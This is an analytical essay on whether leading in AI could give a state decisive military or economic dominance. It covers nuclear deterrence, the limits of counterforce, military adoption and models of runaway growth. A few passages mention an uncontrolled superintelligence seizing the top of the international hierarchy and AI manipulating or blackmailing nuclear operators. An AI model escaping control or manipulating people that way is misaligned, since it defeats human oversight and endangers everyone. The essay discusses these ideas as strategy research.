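# Whether leading in AI gives a state decisive advantage, and the case against a monopoly

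## What leading in AI means, and what would count as decisive

On 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson that artificial intelligence (AI) was the future of all humankind, bringing "colossal opportunities" and threats that are hard to predict. Whoever becomes "the leader in this sphere", he said, "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", as the Associated Press (2017) translated it. Gant News reported that he wanted to keep a monopoly out of any one "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia came to lead in AI, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

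Putin's exact words come from press translations. The Kremlin's English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), covers only his opening remarks, which do not mention AI. The press reports agree on the substance, though. Some outlets presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, but Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin did not say that.

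Both ideas have recurred since. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited Putin with moving AI out of the laboratories and into the centre of international politics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a shorter version of his claim about AI leadership from US President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Putin repeated his warning against monopoly in later speeches, this time directing it at the West, as GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reports.

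Two terms in the famous sentence need defining before anyone can judge it. "Leader" can refer to at least four different positions, and "ruler of the world" is the far end of a scale on which most advantages are much more modest. According to *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, neither superpower has said what winning would mean, because each is divided internally, and military victory is only one of three competing views.

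### What there is to lead in

Much of the debate concerns AI that does not yet exist, or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. The exact threshold is a matter of taste. Rendall and colleagues require AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites economists who require it to perform every task that humans can, and the charter of the developer OpenAI, which defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The choice matters because a system that can replace an average office worker would do different things for a state than one that can match the best weapons designers.

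Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues compare the gap to the one between people and frogs. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because AI systems would be doing the research that improves AI. They call this rapid progress an intelligence explosion. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres.

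A state can lead in AI by having the best models or the most compute. Having the best models means in practice that companies on its territory build them. The two kinds of lead go together to some extent, but compute also limits how many copies of a finished model can work at once, so a state with a slightly worse model and far more chips may get more work done.

Use in the economy is a separate matter. Sytsma distinguishes "technology quality", how effective AI systems are at raising productivity, from "deployment", how far an economy turns those systems into productive labour. Even a very capable model adds little to national output if few firms use it in their work. Military use has its own obstacles in procurement, training and testing, and an army does not need its own country to have built the best model. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, stresses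 how fast model capability spreads through published research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two armed forces may therefore start from nearly the same model and differ mainly in how well they use it.

The United States clearly leads China in compute, but China could trail in compute for years and still come out ahead in adoption. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025, and with the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud and platform companies were then planning for a single year. It also reports that Chinese policymakers and most of China's AI industry concentrate on making models cheaper to run and on getting them into use. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* reaches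 a similar view. It counts five races, gives the United States a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI, and calls its position in the other four "far more precarious".

Another list, from Istituto Affari Internazionali's *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?*, has five factors, including regulation and technology diplomacy. None is specifically military. The list works well for judging who shapes the global AI market, but less well for judging whether a state could rule the world, because a state that writes influential rules still depends on others choosing to follow them.

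### From a head start to world domination

The mildest form of advantage is the first-mover advantage, which Sytsma describes as an initial, time-limited lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure. Some writers use the term without the time limit, which makes the claim much larger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a widespread expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage.

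A state has ordinary great-power primacy when it is richer and better armed than the other powers, but they can still refuse, resist and deter it. Most official talk of AI leadership aims at something like this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is far short of ruling the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made the same distinction, saying that the dominant view in American politics favoured a general technological advantage over China, and that a state can pursue one without racing to superintelligence. Some phrases are ambiguous. The AI developer Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 through tighter chip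 controls, curbs on copying American models and faster adoption, and this could mean strong primacy or something stronger.

A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, with losses the winner would accept. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to confer it. First, the jump in military capability would have to be extremely rapid or discontinuous, since other states could keep pace with gradual improvement by building their own systems. Second, superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They observe that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China today but will not risk losing a major city to try. Military superiority is not decisive while that risk still deters the stronger state. They add that with AGI, as distinct from superintelligence, a state might gain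 more from spreading the technology through its economy than from having developed it first. The first state to build AGI might therefore not be the one that benefits most from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the broadest term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". These advantages need not be military. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, asks whether the leading country could reach this position just by growing much faster than everyone else, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. What counts as decisive also depends on how strong the opposition is. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate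 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Several states can already devastate the world with nuclear weapons but cannot govern it, so domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, as the same page notes.

A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's sense, exists when an initial lead sets off economic feedback that keeps widening the gap in productivity and income, until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in the time that matters. Suppose one bloc gets twice as much output from AI as its rival. If the ratio falls to 1.8 after a year and 1.6 after two, the leader had a first-mover advantage. If it rises to 2.2 and then 2.5, and the rival's smaller income leaves it less and less able to buy the chips it would need to catch up, the lead is becoming a decisive economic advantage. Sytsma models this process mathematically and treats the advantage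 as a capacity to dominate, separate from any intention to do so. It can follow from a decisive strategic advantage, but it can also grow from a fairly modest lead.

Monopoly, the word in the less famous half of Putin's statement, means sole control of the most capable AI by one state, company or bloc. It describes who holds the technology, not what the holder can do with it. A monopoly does not guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not rule the world. A state could also conceivably dominate without a monopoly. In a companion post to his report, Sytsma points out that cheaper methods may let every country build frontier models without changing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

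### The dominance claim, premise by premise

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" is the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all the others. It is the nearest thing in the current literature to Putin's sentence taken literally. Applied to a state, it needs five premises:

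1. AI can yield overwhelming military or economic power.
2. One state gets there clearly first.
3. The gap between that state and its rivals lasts or widens.
4. The rivals cannot neutralise the advantage.
5. The state controls both the developer and the systems.

The case that AI could give a state overwhelming power starts from what very capable AI might invent or run. Amadori and colleagues list the usual candidates: new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to defeat a nuclear strike, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that mass-produces all of these. If none of them works as hoped, and economic growth does not provide the same power instead, the result is roughly what they call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work and changes economies a great deal, but no state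 gains the means to prevail over all the others. Leadership in AI would then matter about as much as leadership in earlier industrial technologies. Rendall and colleagues report one reason sceptics give for expecting this, which is that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

A state that gets there "clearly first" may still not be far enough ahead to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) numbers the successive capability levels of frontier AI, starting with today's as level 1. Advocates of racing seem to imagine some level N that beats everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. But perhaps no such level exists, and dominance requires something more like level 30 against level 15. In that case, a state could reach every level first and never be far enough ahead. If several states arrive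 close together, the old balance of power continues with more dangerous technology. Even if the dominance claim is true, at most one party can win, as Rendall and colleagues remark, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States, so the claim doesn't prove that racing will end well for America.

How long the gap must last depends on what the leader does with it. One argument is that AI that improves AI makes any lead grow. Another is that a short lead is enough if the state acts before it ends. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, since months might separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the belief in a lasting gap the "durable lead assumption" and finds it throughout current policy debate.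 Defenders of the assumption point out that a frontier data centre costs billions, which competitors struggle to match, but falling compute requirements weaken that argument. If the gap closes before the leader has used it, the leader is left with a first-mover advantage and whatever profit or prestige it gained in the meantime.

Rivals can try to neutralise the advantage during a project or after it succeeds. While it is under way, they can steal the model, sabotage the data centres or threaten war, and Katzke and Futerman argue that they will have strong reasons to do so if they can see where the project is heading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that current cybersecurity cannot prevent a capable state from stealing a model, and they expect both sabotage and physical attacks in a serious race. Once the advanced system exists, rivals can only retaliate or take countermeasures. Rendall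 and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the steps a nuclear power might take to protect its deterrent. If rivals can stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, the outcome depends on how they do it. Theft could leave two states with much the same systems, successful deterrence could leave the leader stronger but unable to dictate, and an attack on the data centres could start a great-power war before any state had gained the advantage.

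The last premise is easy to overlook because people speak of "America" or "China" building AI, when companies and laboratories do most of the building. Even if the first four premises hold, a company might refuse to hand over its systems, or a small group inside the government might take them for itself. That company or group, rather than the state as its citizens knew it, might then dominate the world, because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a system strong enough to overpower foreign militaries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. People may also fail to control the systems themselves. According to Amadori and colleagues, this is where the dominance doctrine differs from the "extinction doctrine", whose proponents have the same expectations about the pace and power of AI but deny that anyone is on course to keep superintelligence under control. Rendall and colleagues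 think that an escaped superintelligence might itself end up at the top of the international hierarchy. In his 2017 report on Putin's talk, Meyer had already written that the power might go to whoever developed the leading AI, or to the AI itself.

Because the claim needs all five premises, it can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give the whole claim about a one in three chance. Some of the premises also conflict. Very fast progress makes a clear and lasting lead more plausible, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it also makes losing control of the system most likely. And the more firmly governments believe that AI would bring decisive advantage, the more they will risk to stop a rival from gaining it, which weakens the assumption that nobody will interfere. A slower, economic route eases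 the first conflict, but it gives rivals years to copy, catch up or combine against the leader.

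## Whether AI could give one state military dominance

Katzke and Futerman judge military dominance by whether the leading AI state could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. To retaliate, the victim needs some of its weapons to survive the first strike, somebody with authority to get an order to them, and a few warheads to reach their targets. An attacker with superior AI would need to prevent only one of these steps, but it would have to be almost certain of success, because it could lose one or more of its own cities if it made a mistake.

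In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon explains why so little retaliation is enough. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do its worst to the population. A nuclear-armed state can skip that step. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger party can throw the other even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which each side bids with the risk it is willing to run, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still bid. A state with a huge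 lead in drones or national income may therefore fail to move a nuclear-armed opponent that cares more about what is at stake.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the leader's mercy, and only this level fits Putin's phrase about ruling the world.

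### The case for overwhelming superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the claim in his 2024 essays, which Katzke and Futerman quote. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its sole owner might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. A state would find it much harder to prepare for several generations of unfamiliar weapons arriving together than for an enemy's next missile.

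*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quantifies this idea with a thought experiment. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would advance by a further century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, detection technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the boat's service life. The paper also points out that private money is funding the acceleration. The US Department of Defense planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, while private AI investment in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024 and the largest cloud companies then spent several times as much on infrastructure. A government with access to the resulting systems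 would gain a second research effort on the scale of its own.

The industrial revolution is a precedent for an economic lead becoming a military one. In 1790, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's was 6 and India's was below 2. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

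The Aztecs could not destroy Seville, and no colonised people could destroy London, so both precedents show only what a wide technological gap does to people who cannot retaliate against the conqueror's homeland. Cortés was also helped by many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. The European colonial conquests took generations, and several rival empires shared them without any one ruling the others. The argument for dominance over China, Russia or the United States has to show that AI could leave a nuclear power equally unable to retaliate.

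### Ways past the nuclear deterrent

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy because they are hard to find. Russia and three NATO countries rely on this. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), describes how AI might help find them. Navies could place sensors in chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use pattern recognition to detect passing submarines. On land, drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined the data fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. Pruet and colleagues add that better superconductors would make magnetic sensors more practical at sea. Generative AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

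The attacker would have to locate nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at the same time, track them until its own weapons arrived, and then destroy them along with any bombers in the air and warheads in deep storage. The defender can make each of these tasks harder with decoys and more hiding places. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues in his book on AI and nuclear war that combining sensor data on this scale may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Fearon's most persuasive objection is that nobody could rehearse the whole attack, with its thousands of uncertain steps, against a real opponent. Even a very capable AI system would therefore have no sound basis for telling a president that the attack would probably work.

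A near-perfect missile defence would make an opponent's launch useless. A state could also combine it with an imperfect first strike. A state that has 400 warheads and loses 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack could fire the remaining 20. If the attacker's defences stop each warhead with 90 per cent probability, and the interceptions are independent, two warheads get through on average and the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent. To push that chance below 10 per cent, the defences would have to stop about 99.5 per cent of the warheads. In practice failures would not be independent, since one software flaw could affect every interceptor.

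The opponent would also respond before any war began. It could build more missiles, add decoys, use hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably, or abandon missiles altogether. According to Fearon, Russian worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A perfect shield against missiles would give every threatened state a reason to find other delivery methods, so the leader would have to block those too.

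Cyberattacks on command and control would leave the weapons intact but stop orders from reaching them. Fears of such attacks predate today's AI, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* links them to Russian cyber operations, including those against Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. For the attack to be decisive, the intruder would have to stay hidden until the chosen moment, disable every channel, and keep them down long enough to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon thinks a command system would recover from a purely digital attack, and recommends isolating it more strictly from outside networks and using paper tables of randomised codes. Isolation does not stop every attack, since Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection. But Iran replaced the centrifuges, which fits Fearon's view that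 the damage is likely to be temporary.

Governments can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead without the leadership. According to Horowitz, most accounts of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system say that it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Such a system makes a decapitating strike much less attractive, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. AI might leave fewer people in a position to make that judgement, or make them less inclined to doubt the system.

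Entirely new weapons are the hardest to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues mention cyberweapons that suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and advanced drones, but class them all as subnuclear. Such weapons would hurt an opponent badly without stopping it from retaliating. A "fog of war machine", which deceives the enemy about what is happening, could matter more if it delayed the decision to retaliate. Pruet and colleagues also suggest that a side whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that the other cannot see in time. This advantage has limits, since a general who chooses between attack routes by tossing a coin in private will surprise even a perfect strategist.

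Fearon has no countermeasure for one capability, mass manipulation. If an AI system could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force, or the leaders above them, secure submarines would be of little help. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, not obedience. He also objects that people in this debate tend to respond to each countermeasure by imagining a new power. He argues that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. That is a good reply to people who want to race, but it does not make the unknown weapons any less likely.

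### Whether the countermeasures would come in time

Much of the disagreement between Fearon and the believers in dominance is about timing. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a force that did not change. He expects the threatened state to notice and adapt, as states did during the Cold War, although he warns that the resulting arms race could itself be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues are less confident that states would adapt, because armed forces have never experienced a century of military science arriving in a decade, and a breakthrough made inside a data centre might give outsiders very little to notice.

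Fearon argues that turning new ideas into military power still takes production and training, which slow the leader as well as the follower. Filling an ocean with new sensors would take years, and other navies would probably notice some of the work. Cyberattacks are the exception because software needs no factory. They are the most likely route to a sudden advantage, but their effects are also the least likely to last.

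Whether AI could give a state military dominance may also depend on the opponent. Russia has thousands of warheads spread across submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers, while North Korea probably has a few dozen. AI could make the smallest arsenals vulnerable long before it threatened the largest ones. The state leading in AI might then be able to coerce some nuclear states but not dominate the rest.

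Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and experts, and none was confident they could predict how this will go. The retired general Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The paper leaves open whether capabilities will improve smoothly with more resources or jump at certain thresholds. A decisive advantage would require such jumps. OpenAI sells these systems and has a commercial interest in governments regarding them as strategically vital, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's more dramatic scenarios, though the paper also openly presents the evidence against rapid scientific acceleration.

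Even if deterrence holds, the leader in AI could gain a lot. Fearon thinks, for example, that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Once both sides had the technology, he expects it would favour the defender, because an attacking army has to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. He does not consider such battlefield gains particularly new in military history. That view may understate the danger to the many states without nuclear weapons. Deterrence protects them only as far as a nuclear-armed ally is willing to take risks on their behalf, so dominance below the nuclear level could still give one country great power over much of the world.

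### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The early American monopoly on atomic bombs is a precedent for one state having a weapon that its main rival could not match. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, although historians still argue about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. In Europe, the monopoly let the United States send most of its army home and still offer its allies some protection against a much larger Soviet force. It may have deterred an invasion, but it is unclear whether Stalin wanted one.

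The American nuclear monopoly failed to achieve more than it achieved. The Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States got around the blockade with an airlift that lasted until the following year, rather than forcing the Soviets to back down by threatening to bomb Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

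Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But in 1946 the United States had only about ten bombs, and it would have had to deliver them by aircraft over a very large country. A war could also have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe. And American leaders did not want to start another world war, or to kill enormous numbers of civilians to prevent a danger that might never come.

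In another chapter of the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from the period. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, which led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks that the ambiguous years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, and that AGI could calm crises by helping leaders foresee how others would react. The Berlin blockade supports her only in part. In 1948 everyone knew which side had the bomb, but not whether Washington would use it. Better forecasting might have reduced that doubt, but Stalin could equally have concluded from it that the blockade was safe to try. Her optimism also depends on rivals being able to observe each other's progress, which a state seeking a surprise advantage would try to prevent.

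The US nuclear monopoly is a useful comparison for AI in one important respect, because sole possession of a terrifying weapon did not make the Soviet Union obey. The Soviet Union had a large army and a strong interest in resisting, and it guessed correctly that the United States would hesitate. Today's rivals can resist in the same way and can also retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI faces a harder task than the United States did in 1948.

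In other respects the analogy may understate what AI could do. A superintelligence might be able to design its own successor, which an atomic bomb could not do. In the late 1940s the United States was also reluctant to use the bomb because it was so destructive, and much of that restraint might disappear if AI offered a way to disarm an opponent with few deaths. The leading state would then be closer to a strategic monopoly than the United States ever was, provided it could first find a way to prevent retaliation.

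### What armed forces do with the technology

All of this assumes that the state with the best AI would also have the best AI-equipped military. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that the leader in a technology often isn't the one whose military uses it best. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which armed forces can build into almost anything, and says that its effect on power depends mainly on how they adopt it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, being the world's best at using battleships, saw it mostly as a base for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country got access to railways, rifles and the telegraph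 at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them.

Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity" holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs slow down poor countries, while the need for organisational change can hold back even the strongest militaries. Software that sorts drone footage, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, threatens nobody's career and spreads easily. Replacing expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the pilots who tend to run air forces. Horowitz blames such resistance for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. He expects a first mover to keep its edge longer if the crucial applications come from secret military research or need computing power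 that few can afford. If they come from commercial software, others should catch up faster.

Recent wars fit this theory fairly well, though the evidence is indirect. Fearon credits early and skilful use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold off Russia. Neither country led the world in AI, and Azerbaijan had bought many of its drones from Turkey and Israel. But much of what the drones did involved little AI, and the armies differed in many other ways, so the two wars are better evidence about the benefit of adopting a new technology well than about the benefit of having a better AI model.

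*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integrated into military systems and processes. But Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process", and compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Horowitz reports that a key obstacle to adoption in the American military is the fear that critical systems containing AI may be difficult to validate fully. The difficulty is especially clear for systems that detect nuclear attacks, because developers have no large set of real attacks on which to train or test them. Horowitz also expects trust in AI to lag behind its performance at some stages and exceed it at others. The military that adopted AI fastest could therefore rely on systems that work less well than its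 commanders believe.

Horowitz's 2018 argument was about narrow systems built for particular tasks, and he deliberately excluded AGI. An AGI that could reorganise supply lines, write training programmes and redesign a force might remove some of the bottlenecks he describes, but it would still face admirals and ministries who stood to lose from its advice. Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be that one country uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient than any other's, and that this depends more on how well the country's government and society work than on the AI itself.

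## Whether the leading economy could outgrow the rest

A state that cannot disarm its rivals might still leave them far behind economically. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers how one country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He asks only whether this is economically possible, not whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

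### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be about eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this because it would let a country turn output into labour. At present a country that gets richer cannot use the money to produce millions of extra adult workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, it could spend the money on chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Growth would then accelerate as the economy expanded. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

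Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. Under this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

If k = 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, they initially grow at 2 per cent and 1 per cent a year. After 40 years the larger one has reached 10 and the smaller one 1.67, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. After 49 years they are at 100 and 1.96, a ratio of about 51. By then the larger economy is growing at 100 per cent a year and the smaller one still at less than 2 per cent. In year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

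Davidson also explains the effect as a fixed lead in time. An economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both are growing at 3 per cent. Suppose both follow the same accelerating path, with the rival reaching each point 14 years later. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large. Davidson thinks the most advanced possible technology might let an economy double in weeks, far faster than his argument requires.

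### Trade, supply chains and copying

The equation treats each country as if it grew on its own, but countries trade. If several smaller economies trade freely with one another, their growth depends on their combined size. Suppose the economy of size 2 faces a bloc of three economies of size 1. By the same equation, the bloc grows from 3 to 30 in 30 years, while the economy of size 2 reaches only 5. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone got the same AI at the same time, the rest of the world could outgrow it.

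Davidson replies that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could still outgrow the rest, and that the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8. If the United States increased its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce about 72 per cent of the world total. With the same increase, China, which starts from a fifth, would produce two thirds. Britain is a weak precedent, though, because even the first industrial power never came close to producing half of world output.

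An alliance might find it easier than a single country to pass half of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 per cent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. The total is 50.5 per cent, so the alliance would lose its majority if any member left.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could expand its chip production. Davidson accepts that ending trade would cause large economic losses, but thinks a country might do it anyway. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also cut its ties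 gradually, or use the threat of cutting them to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. If its economy were doubling every year, it might accept losing a few months of growth in exchange for permanent superiority.

That reply assumes the losses would fall evenly. A country that depended on a single foreign supplier for something essential might lose much more than its rivals, and the supplier could demand a large share of the gains from AI in return for its help.

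Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make for itself. Japan and later China used this to grow much faster than the United States during the twentieth century. AI developers reveal a lot even when they publish no models. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing power on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any system on sale and take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

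A government could try to stop its technology from spreading abroad, but it would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. When an American firm sells advanced machinery to a German one, both firms gain, and Germany as a whole also learns something about how to make the machinery. The firms have little reason to care about that last effect, so the US government would have to restrict such sales itself and accept a poorer America in the short term in exchange for a larger share of the world economy.

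Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems to foreign manufacturers, because AI that can design robots is worth most when combined with a factory that can build them. The first self-replicating robots, and the robots they build, might then be made mostly in places like Germany. American companies might still collect the profits, or even buy the factories, but the United States would find it very hard to keep the technology to itself.

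Copying only helps if it is fast enough. If the leader's AI did decades of engineering in a year, foreign engineers who needed two years to understand a new machine would end up with an obsolete one. But they would probably have AI too, either their own or the leader's. A follower with slightly worse AI might copy almost as quickly as the leader invents, but a follower with no comparable AI would be too slow for copying to help.

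The last objection Davidson considers is that such a victory would set a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control 1 per cent of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, or its members might use AI to make binding promises, or they might just take the risk. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. The objection is more serious for an alliance, which is also the kind of bloc most likely to start with a majority of world output.

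Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and ran its economy with obedient AI systems, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. He thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

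### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also gain by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals together. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Its rivals would understand how much they stood to lose and might insist on shares proportional to their economies. The expansion would then leave the relative sizes of the economies unchanged.

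Even if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose that the United States produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better, and claims 90 per cent of the solar system. Eventually it will run out of things to invent and the other countries will catch up in technology, but they will have only a tenth of the resources. The argument therefore supports the claim that a country could stay dominant much more than the claim that it could become dominant.

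### What most economists expect

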